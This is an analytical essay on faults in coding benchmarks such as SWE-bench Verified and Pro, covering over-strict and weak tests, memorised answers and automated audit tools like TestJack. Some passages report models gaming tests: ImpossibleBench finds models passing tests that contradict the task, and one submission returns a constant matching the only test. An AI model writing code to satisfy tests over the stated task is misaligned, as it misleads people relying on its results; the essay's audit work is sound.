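By August 2024, when it released SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI knew that some tests reject correct work. Three experts had independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, looking for vague descriptions and tests that might reject valid solutions. The screening removed 68.3% of the sample, according to *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), and the published set had 500 tasks.

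By early 2026, progress on those 500 tasks had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To learn whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and published the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

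| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which enforce one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check behaviour the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. That figure is closer to a minimum, since the audit left out the other 362 tasks, where a test may be just as narrow but happen to match what o3 writes. In its summary, OpenAI attributes the full 59.4% to tests that reject correct submissions, but its breakdown puts 54.3% in the narrow and wide groups. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

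If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best reported score was within three points of that. The slowdown could therefore have come largely from models having few fair tasks left to solve. But models did pass some tasks that looked impossible, which was a further problem for the benchmark.

### Two tasks that correct patches fail

OpenAI's example of a narrow test is the task pylint-4551. Pylint is a tool for checking Python code, and it includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of the classes in a code base. The issue complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, notes in the code such as `a: str`, which indicates that `a` should hold text. It asks for the type to appear in the diagram. The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue doesn't contain. The tests import it directly:

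`from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation`

Python executes the import before it runs any test in the file. If a patch has no function with that name in that place, the import raises an error and the whole file fails. A model could therefore make pyreverse draw every diagram correctly and still fail the task.

The wide example is sympy-18199, from a mathematics library. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers *x* that satisfy

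*xⁿ* ≡ *a* (mod *p*),

which means that *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. The issue reports that the function misses the solution *x* = 0 when *p* divides *a*. With *a* = 17 × 17, *n* = 5 and *p* = 17, for instance, both 0⁵ and 289 leave a remainder of 0, so 0 belongs in the answer.

The pull request, however, resolved three issues. According to its summary, the function now supports composite moduli (values of *p* that are not prime). The benchmark's task description came from only one of the issues, but its tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often implement the described fix correctly but fail the tests for the other two issues.

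Both tasks produce false fails, but they need different repairs. A test that ran pyreverse and inspected the diagram would accept a helper function with any name. Repairing the SymPy task would require adding the missing issues to the description or deleting their tests.

### When a pass is suspicious

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. One was django-14725, whose tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. It then implemented the parameter, noting that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

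How strongly a pass suggests memory depends on how hard the name is to guess. The relevant quantity is the likelihood ratio

P(pass | the model has seen the fix) / P(pass | it has not).

Suppose a model that has seen the fix passes half the time. If a model that hasn't seen it would guess the required name once in 50 attempts, a pass is 25 times as likely from the model that has, so it is strong evidence of exposure. If the name is an obvious one that a third of programmers would choose, a pass is only 1.5 times as likely, so it is very weak evidence. `get_annotation` may well be closer to the second case.

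Models can often guess details that a task description omits. Aggarwal and Hu describe tasks whose tests require a fixed ordering or an exact error message that the description doesn't specify, and nearly all the leading systems pass them. A model can also infer a name from the conventions of the surrounding code. GPT-5.2 seems to have picked up `edit_only` from Django's release notes, which a human Django developer might also have read. Its pass depended on information from outside the task, but that information need not have come from the benchmark.

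OpenAI therefore also tested for memorisation directly. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the gold patch, and 15 turns to get the same details from another model. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the gold patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Because GPT-5 could have revealed the answers in its questions, a judge model checked the strong cases for leaks and people reviewed the published ones. The results show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but they don't give a reliable estimate of the share.

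Other researchers found similar signs. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), models named the file containing the bug with up to 76% accuracy from the issue text alone. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task about musical harmony, whose hidden test checks four vocal ranges that the instructions don't state. The model Kimi-K3.1-Pro recited all four. Music textbooks give standard vocal ranges, so the model might have learned them there. A comparison with its predecessor gives stronger evidence. During ordinary attempts at 63 tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro produced possible hidden requirements on nine, and Kimi-K3 on one.

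A test with an unstated requirement can lower the score of a capable model and raise the score of one that has seen the answer. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

### SWE-bench Pro lasts five months

SWE-bench Pro seemed to solve the pylint problem. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript. Each task has a human-written specification that gives the problem, the requirements and the interface, which should tell the model the names that the tests will use. OpenAI had also found fewer and milder signs of memorisation, and no model could reproduce a complete gold patch.

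Within eight months the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI audited them and published the results in July 2026. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts at each task, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two reviews of those 286 then ran in parallel:

- Investigator agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, examined each task several times. They could run the tests and read nearby code, which helps to distinguish a gap that the project's conventions fill from a real omission. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
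- Five software engineers examined each task. They formed a view from the description, the tests and the gold patch before they looked at the filter's analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

The engineers were stricter than the agents and more often gave a task several labels. Where the agents had assigned a category of fault, the engineers' judgements overlapped with it in 74% of cases. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (roughly 69 tasks), and the agents in 4.1% (roughly 30).

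Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the audit can't show how many broken tasks the filter missed. Like the debate audit of BigCodeBench, the filter may have missed weak tests in particular.

More detailed specifications also created more ways for a task's description to contradict its tests. One task is to write a function that prints entries in a table of contents. The examples in its description have one space before a vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two, so a model that copies the examples exactly fails.

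OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. It called for new benchmarks with tasks written for the purpose by experienced developers, rather than taken from pull requests.

### Repairing Pro without rewriting it to fit the tests

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) tried to save the benchmark with *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, an October revision that repairs 391 of the 731 tasks and discards 89. The total of 480 is larger than OpenAI's estimate partly because the two counts cover different things. In 247 of the tasks, the main fault was in the grading software or the environment, such as a script that ran a project's entire test suite when only one package mattered. Another 141 had a requirement that the tests enforced but the instructions didn't state, and in 15 the instructions contradicted the tests.

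Dan and colleagues used stricter repair rules than the BigCodeBench audit, which changed the description of task 120 to match a test that probably had an off-by-one mistake. They did not allow engineers to rewrite an instruction to agree with a wrong test, and they generally discarded a task if its tests were at fault. If the instructions were incomplete, an engineer added the missing behaviour without explaining how the gold patch implements it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, then wrote a solution from the new text alone, and the repair went ahead only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This checked the tests against an independent program, whereas the BigCodeBench pipeline relied on the reference solution.

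Models had audited the tasks and flagged 200 for the 23 engineers to judge. The engineers rejected the complaints about 45 of them as false alarms. Most of the rejected complaints were that the instructions gave away the solution.

Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks, which suggests that few of its earlier failures reflected a lack of ability. The score is somewhat flattering, though, because the auditors used failed attempts by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 to find faulty tasks. They were therefore more likely to notice a fault that made one of those models fail than one that made only a competitor fail.

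Stating every requirement also causes problems. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) studies the names that benchmarks add to their descriptions as hints. If there are too few, the model has to guess what the tests will call, but too many reveal how the reference solution works and make the task easier than the original job.

### Audits by agents, without debate

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* introduced BenchGuard in April 2026. The system checks a task for contradictions between its instruction, reference program, evaluation script and environment. A single prompt directs a model to examine these parts in order. The model must then merge findings that one fix would resolve, so that a single mistake isn't reported several times.

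In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, BenchGuard found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators confirmed. One instruction names a file of heart recordings, but the reference program reads a different file. Another asks for a list of drugs in SMILES notation, which represents molecules as strings of characters, but the evaluation script looks for a drug's ordinary name. Nine experts had helped review the benchmark before its release.

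The researchers also measured how much it helps an auditing model to see the results of running code, beyond reading the task. They first gave each model only the task definition, then added a program that an agent had written, the program's result and the evaluation log.

| Auditing model | Defects found from the definition | Defects found with an agent's program and results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
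| GPT-5.4 | 7 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

An actual program can expose faults that are hard to imagine from the text. For example, a script may look reasonable until it rejects correct results because they are in a different order. But there were only 12 defects, so each one counts for about eight percentage points, and the list came from BenchGuard's own audits. On BixBench, a benchmark of biological data analysis, the added evidence helped only some models.

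BixBench provides a more independent test, because experts had already revised 17 of 50 tasks, correcting 24 issues. Five models together matched 20 of the 24, or 83.3%, while the best single model matched 13. The whole audit cost less than $15.

BenchGuard's precision, the share of its complaints that are real, is harder to establish. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* reports the share of findings that match known defects, counting only tasks that have such defects. With partial matches included, this share for Claude Opus 4.6 on ScienceAgentBench was 58.1% when the model was given the definition alone and 67.6% when it was also given the agent's program. The researchers don't treat this as true precision, since a finding may be correct even if the experts missed it. In one BixBench task, the reference program silently drops two samples, which all five models flagged and the experts had missed.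 Such cases were uncommon. Of 272 BixBench findings that didn't match an expert's revision, the researchers rated 24 as strong possible inconsistencies, and those 24 described only five distinct problems.

In May, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) applied the idea on a much larger scale in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. Their system, Auto Benchmark Audit, gives a coding agent the task's files and command-line tools, and the agent must cite a file for every issue it reports. They ran it on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it reported major issues, the kind that make a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 14.1% for coding, lower than in most fields, and highest for safety benchmarks, at 42.2%.

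Human reviewers then checked samples of the findings. A strict match means the reviewer confirmed the complaint as stated, and a partial match means the complaint was close.

| Findings checked | Number | Strict precision | Precision with partial matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major issues, from reading the tasks | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Minor issues, from reading the tasks | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major issues in SWE-bench Verified, with records of agents' attempts | 25 | 92% | 96% |

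If 73% held for every flagged task, the share with major issues would fall from 25.7% to about 19%. The true figure could be higher, because Auto Benchmark Audit also misses faults. It found 14 of the 21 issues that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 independently fixed, or 17 counting partial matches. In SWE-bench Verified, it flagged pylint-4551 and sympy-18199 without searching the web or looking up the pull requests.

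Like BenchGuard, the system finds more when it can see attempts at the task. Across eight benchmarks, seeing records of agents' work and test results raised the share of tasks in which it found major issues by 8.5 percentage points. Reading alone, without those records, overlapped only moderately with the fuller audit, identifying on average 53% of the major issues the fuller audit found. Wang and colleagues still consider reading alone robust, because it often finds the same serious problems.

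### What debate transcripts would add

An agent's record contains a program, the steps that produced it and the test results. A debate transcript adds a second program and an argument about which reading of the task is right. Only the argument requires a debate, and the comparisons above suggest that the other evidence is useful. The BigCodeBench audit lacked a trial in which one evaluator reads a task without attempts at it, with attempts, and with the debaters' arguments added. BenchGuard's comparison is close to the first part of that trial, reading with and without attempts, but neither BenchGuard nor Auto Benchmark Audit tried adding debaters' arguments.

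A second debater can explain why a program that fails the tests still follows a fair reading of the description. Aggarwal and Hu get something similar from a single model, with no opponent to supply the program. Their prompt tells the model to list everything the tests demand, mark what the description leaves open, and describe a reasonable solution that would fail.

The audit used two models as judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and flagged a task only if both objected. On tasks held back for testing, the pair caught 100 of the 112 that people had identified as too strict (89%) and wrongly flagged four of the 94 sound ones (4%). GPT-6.1 Sol alone would have wrongly flagged 17. The false-alarm rate is probably higher than 4% on difficult tasks, because at least 90% of leading systems solve each of the sound tasks tested. Showing the judges the gold patch made no measurable difference.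 The debate audit of BigCodeBench has no comparable measure of false alarms.

The various audits of the two benchmarks give broadly similar estimates, although they count somewhat different faults:

| Audit | Benchmark | Share of tasks with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Verified | At least 16% faulty |
| Aggarwal and Hu, November 2026 | Verified | 23% with tests that are too strict |
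| OpenAI, July 2026 | Pro | 27% or 34% broken |
| Dan and colleagues, October 2026 | Pro | 21% with unstated or contradicted requirements |
| Aggarwal and Hu, November 2026 | Pro | 35% with tests that are too strict |

Reading the task carefully and looking at a few attempts already finds many faults at low cost, and there is better evidence for the accuracy of these methods than for that of debate. Debate may still find ambiguities that they miss, but its extra expense needs to be justified.

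### Whether faulty tasks change rankings

A benchmark with faulty tests could still rank models correctly if every model lost about the same number of points. Ding examined this in October 2026 with a static audit, which inspects tasks without running them. The audit looked for tests that depend on names and file paths the task never states. Ding calls this mismatch between task and tests a specification-oracle gap. Failure rates were 80.6% on tasks with such tests and 48.4% on the others, but the models' rankings stayed the same.

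Part of that 32-point difference may come from difficulty, since changes that introduce new names and files are often larger. Aggarwal and Hu found a wider gap on SWE-bench Verified, where the top 30 submissions solved 31% of flagged tasks on average and 88% of the rest. The gap exceeded 50 points at every level of difficulty, so difficulty can't explain all of it.

The researchers also tested whether the failed patches had been wrongly rejected. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the tests of flagged tasks without seeing the patches, and the researchers reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the fix. Of these, 61% now passed. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, most of them from five tasks. In four of those tasks, the patches they inspected had missed a related case that the original test was right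 to check. Some of the 61% must also have passed when they should have failed.

If all of those passes counted, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 would change rank, by up to ten places. Wang and colleagues also report that removing faulty tasks shifts the rankings and raises average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The higher average is expected, because removing tasks that most systems fail raises nearly every system's score, and it does not by itself show that the order changed.

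Simple arithmetic helps to reconcile these results with Ding's. Let *q* be the share of faulty tasks, *u* a system's score on the sound tasks and *v* its score on the faulty ones. Its total score is

(1 − *q*)*u* + *qv*.

Faulty tasks can easily reorder systems with similar scores but will rarely reorder systems that are far apart. If one system leads by *d* points on the sound tasks, a rival overtakes it overall by leading on the faulty tasks by more than *d*(1 − *q*)/*q* points, where *q* is the share of tasks that are faulty. Aggarwal and Hu count 117 faulty tasks and 383 sound ones in SWE-bench Verified. A one-point lead on the sound tasks is about four tasks, which a rival can cancel by guessing or remembering the hidden details of four faulty ones. Canceling a ten-point lead would take about 38.

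The order of systems with similar scores was already uncertain. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined 29 pairs of entries at the top of SWE-bench Verified and found no statistically significant difference within any pair. When 28 of 30 submissions change places in such a table, many of the moves may therefore be noise. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) sensibly proposes that the gap between neighbours should exceed both the error from having a limited number of tasks and the error from wrong verdicts.

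Submissions gain between 33 and 60 tasks. The 33 that they all gain can't affect their order, but the remaining difference of up to 27 tasks is worth up to 5.4 points, enough to matter in a close comparison. Memorisation makes the problem worse because it gives an advantage on the tasks where an unexposed system has to guess. The finding that rankings held is reassuring about large differences between systems, provided that none of them had seen far more of the answers than the others.

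### A leaderboard with an audit trail

In November 2026 Jatin Ganhotra proposed a rule for anyone who publishes such scores: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every score to come with five disclosures:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed;
- which names and other interface details the tests require without stating them;
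- what the publisher did to limit memorisation;
- how much uncertainty remains;
- a second score on the cleaner tasks, where some tasks are cleaner than others.

The same rule would cover the private benchmarks that companies quote in product announcements. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE without disclosing its contents or how anyone had checked it. Warnings about public scores can also be easy to overlook. In the same announcement, OpenAI put an asterisk beside the SWE-bench Pro result and noted evidence of memorisation, three months before it withdrew its recommendation.

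Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for publishing the conclusions of its two audits without labels for individual tasks. The criticism is fair, because without those labels nobody can check the 59.4% or 30% figures, or recompute old scores with the faulty tasks removed. Task-level labels have already helped Aggarwal and Hu, who could test their judges partly because OpenAI's 2024 review had recorded what each engineer thought of each task.

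However, publishing hidden requirements, such as the names that tests expect, could put them in training data, which would let the next model pass by memorization. Adding the names to the task descriptions would be fairer, since every model would get them, but it can reveal part of the solution. A second score that excludes the unfair tasks avoids most of these problems, because a publisher can name the excluded tasks without revealing the detail that made each one unfair.

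## 2024 to 2026: audits find passing code that is wrong

While OpenAI and others were finding correct patches that failed the tests, several groups of researchers examined patches that had passed. They needed a stricter standard than the tests to identify wrong patches, and they chose different ones: a person's reading of the code, the gold patch, or the text of the task. Their estimates of the share of passing patches that are wrong therefore vary, from about 1% to about 20% on SWE-bench Verified.

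*SWE-Bench+* (2024) manually reviewed the passing patches of one GPT-4 agent, looking for tests too weak to detect mistakes and for issues whose text gave away the solution. Yao and colleagues report that removing the affected patches lowered the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%. That drop doesn't measure the rate of false passes, because a patch copied from the issue can still be correct. *SWE-Bench+* then introduced a new dataset without such giveaways, but weak tests were still a problem there. Each new agent's patches also need another manual review.

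### Tests that the benchmark never ran

SWE-bench scores a patch by running only the test files that the original pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) first ran all of each project's existing test files on 877 patches from three agents, all of which had passed SWE-bench Verified. Sixty-eight of the patches (7.8%) broke something, not counting coding-style violations. For example, one Django patch wrote session data in an old format that the existing decoder apparently couldn't read, and the decoder's test was in a file that SWE-bench didn't run.

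This check takes little work, because nobody has to write a test or interpret an issue. But it still can't find faults that the developers never tested for, so the researchers also built PatchDiff, which applies differential testing to patches. A small model, GPT-4o mini, reads the agent's patch and the gold patch and writes tests meant to pass with one and fail with the other. PatchDiff aims these tests at functions that the developers' tests call directly, since developers probably have firm expectations about those. It found that 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the gold patch.

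Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

One of the 22 concerned SymPy, the mathematics library. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating an ordinary point raised an error about imaginary coordinates. The gold patch corrects the faulty check. The agent's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off, so SymPy then also accepts points that have imaginary coordinates. GenProg made a similar repair to libtiff when it removed the overflow check.

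One case from the plotting library Matplotlib is undecidable because the issue doesn't specify which of two behaviors the user wants. Saving a figure to a file crashed because the figure's canvas could not be saved. The agent's patch leaves the canvas empty when the figure is loaded again, a common way to handle this, while the gold patch keeps it available.

Wang and colleagues estimate from the 22 clear cases and the earlier check that 11.0% of passing patches are wrong. If the 51 undecided patches were all wrong too, the same calculation would give about 31%. More testing can't narrow that range much, because someone has to decide what the issues require.

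### New tests for old tasks

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified and for SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks that are more self-contained. Whenever the gold patch and an agent's patch gave different results, two of the researchers reviewed the tests and the patches. They found 36 tasks with insufficient tests. In one, the plotting library Seaborn had to fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test had missing values in both *x* and *y*. One agent's patch removed them from each list separately, so when only *x* had a missing value, the lists had different lengths and the program raised an error.

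UTBoost counted 345 wrong patches that the two sets' leaderboards had listed as passing. It found them by adding tests and by repairing the program that reads the test logs. On Verified, the repair exposed 79 of the 169 wrong patches. Django sometimes prints a test's name and its result on separate lines, and the program had mistaken a comment, "Regression for #9362", for a test's name. GenProg's faulty scripts had caused a similar problem.

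A later system, from Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, doesn't wait for agents to make mistakes. It invents wrong patches and writes tests to reject them:

1. GPT-5 writes extra tests from the issue, the gold patch and the original tests. It then loosens any that depend on details of the gold patch, such as the exact words of an error message.
2. It adds tests for lines connected with the patch that no test has run.
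3. It writes altered versions of the gold patch, or mutants, that should behave wrongly but still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each mutant really behaves differently.
4. If a wrong mutant passes the new tests too, GPT-5 writes a test that it fails and the gold patch passes. If a harmless variant fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

One issue concerned an astronomy file format in which the word NO, in any capitalization, marks a missing value. A mutant accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No". The original tests contained only the first two, so the mutant passed.

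On SWE-bench Verified, the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (19.8%) from the top 30 submissions. The leading submission's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. UTBoost's tests had rejected only 105 of the same patches.

Stronger tests can also be wrong. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found that in 53 of them the new tests, even after loosening, enforced some peculiarity of the gold patch. They corrected those tests by hand before computing the 19.8%. Excluding the 53 tasks instead gives 1,683 rejections, or 15.2%.

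In Yu and colleagues' main example, a Django issue requests that Django pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must hold text. The gold patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agents' patches don't, and the new test rejects them because they fail when the password is a number. As they summarise it, the issue does not mention numeric passwords, so it is hard to tell whether the conversion is a requirement that any careful programmer would see or an incidental choice by the gold patch's author.

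They also sorted 100 rejected patches by kind of error and found 47 with faulty logic and 35 that fixed only part of the problem. The sorting assumes that each patch contains an error, so it can't be used to check the tests.

### How TestJack looks for a failing test

The system TestJack, which Yao and colleagues released in October 2026, takes its requirements from the task's text and uses the reference solution only to check the tests. Their notation from the beginning explains why. If

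*B*(*T*) ⊆ *B*(*P*) ⊆ *B*(*G*),

a passing submission can still be wrong only in *B*(*P*) \ *B*(*T*), the behaviour that the text requires and the tests don't check. Tests written from the text alone stay inside *B*(*P*), but a model may write down the wrong expected answer. Tests written by comparing a submission with the reference can stray into *B*(*G*) \ *B*(*P*), the reference's incidental choices, and this is what left PatchDiff with so many undecidable cases.

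TestJack therefore looks for a test *t* that meets three conditions, where *R*[*X*] is the code base with patch *X* applied, *G* is the reference and *s* is the submission:

- *t* checks some requirement of the text;
- *t*(*R*[*G*]) = pass;
- *t*(*R*[*s*]) = fail.

Yao and colleagues call such a test a witness. Two model agents search for one, and neither treats passing the official tests as evidence that the submission is correct.

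1. The audit agent sets up three copies of the code base, one with the submission, one with the reference and one with neither. An official test that passes on the third copy says nothing about whether the submission works.
2. It breaks the text into separate requirements, and notes for each whether the official tests cover it and whether the submission meets it.
3. It looks for trouble in the submission: code that the official tests never run, signs of gaming such as expected answers copied into the program, and ordinary bugs.
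4. For each suspected fault it writes a test, which must fail on the submission and pass on the reference.
5. A reviewer agent reads the tests again with the text as its only authority, and throws out any that check something the text doesn't require.

If at least one valid test remains, TestJack counts the submission as refuted.

Suppose the task of finding the second-largest number in a list includes the sentence "Equal numbers count once", but the official tests contain no duplicates. The audit agent would notice the gap and write a test requiring the output 3 for [5, 5, 3]. The reference returns 3 and the model's program returns 5. The reviewer finds the sentence that requires 3, so the program is refuted. Without that sentence, the two programs' outputs would still differ, but the reviewer should reject the test.

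The text implies many requirements without stating them, some more clearly than others. To judge whether an implied requirement is clear enough, Yao and colleagues use the models that wrote the submissions as a sample of readers. If most of the models miss the requirement, TestJack counts the text as at fault and does not refute the submissions. If most of them meet it, the text was evidently clear enough, and TestJack refutes any submission that misses it.

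In a monitoring task, for example, a program reports that a website has recovered after two successful checks in a row. The text doesn't specify whether the counter in that report should show 2 or have already reset to 0. The reference gives 0 and all seven passing submissions gave 2, so TestJack recorded a fault in the text. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this rule, since most models may skip a requirement that is clear. The rule also needs submissions from several models, but GPT-5.6 Sol wrote all the submissions on SWE-bench Verified and Pro.

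### A missing column and a suspicious constant

One SWE-bench Pro task is to make Navidrome, a music server, keep track of each album's image files. The task text requires, among other things, a new database column for the file paths, but the only graded test checks that a folder scan finds `cover.jpg`. A submission by GPT-5.6 Sol finds the file but never creates the column, so it can't store the path. TestJack's witness sets up a temporary database and checks for the column. The project's own database tests also fail on this submission, but the benchmark doesn't run them. Wang and colleagues found the same oversight in SWE-bench Verified.

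The second example is harder to judge. Open Library, an online catalogue, lets readers attach notes to books. The task is to repair the function that moves notes from one book record to another, so that it keeps both notes when two conflict and reports how many could not move. The official test has only one conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol's program reports 1 whenever there are one or more conflicts, and in that case it moves no notes.

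Yao and colleagues do not claim that a constant that happens to match the only test is cheating, though it looks like it, because the text describes its example as recording one failure and a reader could take that literally. Their better evidence is a witness in which one note conflicts and another could move freely, but the program moves neither.

Ordinary benchmarks seldom show whether a model was trying to satisfy the tests or the task description, since the same program usually satisfies both. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses tests that deliberately contradict the description. In the task of finding the second-largest number, for example, the description might require 3 for [5, 5, 3] while the test accepts only 5. Any program that passes such a test therefore violates the description. The leading models of 2025 often passed these tests, and stronger models generally did so more often.

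*ImpossibleBench* calls this cheating, but the word is too harsh for some cases where the contradiction is accidental. A programmer who finds a test that contradicts the description may reasonably believe the test, as the auditors of BigCodeBench did with task 120. Either way, a model that has learned to put the tests first will reproduce their mistakes in its code.

### One in three, mostly from one benchmark

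Yao and colleagues ran TestJack on passing submissions from five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Passing submissions | Refuted | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29.2%) | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| SkillsBench (13 tasks) | 55 | 10 (18.2%) | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks) | 28 | 15 (53.6%) | 35.4% → 16.5% |
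| **Total** | **4,487** | **1,545 (34.4%)** | **50.6% → 33.2%** |

DeepSWE supplies 80% of the refutations. Without it, the share refuted falls from 34.4% to 18.6%, so "one in three" describes this collection of submissions more than benchmarks in general. The DeepSWE result is still surprising, because its makers wrote all 113 tasks from scratch and designed the tests to accept any program with the right behaviour.

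Task length may be part of the explanation. TestJack refutes a submission for a single broken requirement, and its audit agent is instructed to expect between 15 and 60 requirements in a typical task. Suppose 20 of them are untested and a model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others. About 33% of its submissions (1 − 0.98²⁰) will then break at least one requirement. Those submissions are wrong according to the task's text, but most of them break only one requirement.

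On SWE-bench Verified, the estimates now cover a wide range:

| Method | Passing patches | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost's tests | 11,041 | 1.0% |
| TestJack | 805 | 7.6% |
| PatchDiff with human review | 877 | about 11% (estimated) |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041 | 19.8% |

The patches come from different agents, except in the first and last rows, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods by accuracy. But the order is consistent with what each method counts as wrong. SWE-ABS derives its tests largely from the gold patch, while TestJack requires a justification in the text.

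### The cheaper version, and the missing human check

A full audit of every submission is expensive, so Yao and colleagues also tried a version that reuses findings across submissions. An agent first reads the task and writes tests for requirements that the official suite leaves out. The method then audits a few randomly chosen submissions in full and runs every witness it finds on all the task's other submissions.

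One DeepSWE task asks for a new way to store cookies in httpx, a Python library for web requests. Forty-two submissions had passed the official tests. The tests written from the task alone refuted 11 of them. Audits of three of the remaining 31 then produced four more tests, which refuted 13 submissions. One faulty program, by Claude Opus 4.7, imported cookies without their "Secure" mark, which would let the library send them over an unencrypted connection. The official tests covered cookie imports and secure cookies, but not imports of secure cookies.

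On the three benchmarks used to test it, the cheaper version found 72.4% of the submissions that the full audit had refuted, at 15.4% of the cost. But it refuted 1,863 submissions in total. The full audit had refuted only 49.2% of those and had cleared the rest, roughly 950 programs.

Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions. When a witness depends on one reading of the description, the full audit applies it to one submission, while the cheaper version applies it to all of them. The full audit may also have missed real faults in some of the 950, since it stops after three rounds of writing tests for each submission.

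Only human review could settle which explanation is right. Yao and colleagues discuss individual cases in detail but report no human check of a sample of the 1,545 refutations. The 72.4% and the 49.2% both measure agreement with TestJack's own full audit. GPT-5.5 did the auditing and also wrote some of the submissions, so it may miss the kinds of errors it makes itself.

The main result doesn't depend on every refutation being right. If a quarter of them were mistaken, the overall success rate would be 37.6% instead of 33.2%, and if half were, it would be 41.9%. Both are well below the original 50.6%, though the size of the fall is uncertain without the missing check.

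### Where the two assumptions fail

TestJack relies on both inclusions, *B*(*T*) ⊆ *B*(*P*) and *B*(*P*) ⊆ *B*(*G*). Yao and colleagues acknowledge that either can be false, but they set those cases aside because the task itself needs repair in those cases.

Official tests often demand more than the text does, as Aggarwal and Hu found in both SWE-bench Verified and Pro. This doesn't make TestJack's refutations wrong, but it makes the "corrected" success rate one-sided. The true rate is

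passing share − false passes + false fails,

and TestJack, which examines only submissions that passed, can estimate only the first correction. Its rate can go down but never up.

The omitted correction could be just as large. TestJack lowers the SWE-bench Verified score by 6.1 points. Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests would raise the score of each of the 30 submissions they examined by 6.6 to 12 points. Those figures are somewhat too high and come from different submissions, but the original score may still be more accurate than a score with only one of the corrections applied.

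On SWE-bench Pro, 711 of the 1,462 submissions failed. If 31% of those were correct, they would cancel all 219 refutations.

Strict tests may also help explain why TestJack found so few false passes in SWE-bench Verified. If the tests enforce details of the gold patch, passing submissions will tend to resemble it, so they are less likely to fail a test that the gold patch passes.

When the reference solution doesn't meet every requirement in the task text, TestJack discards good tests, just as the BigCodeBench pipeline would. The text of task 120 implied ten dates, but a program that returned nine would pass both the benchmark and the audit. A program that returned ten would fail the benchmark, so nobody would audit it.

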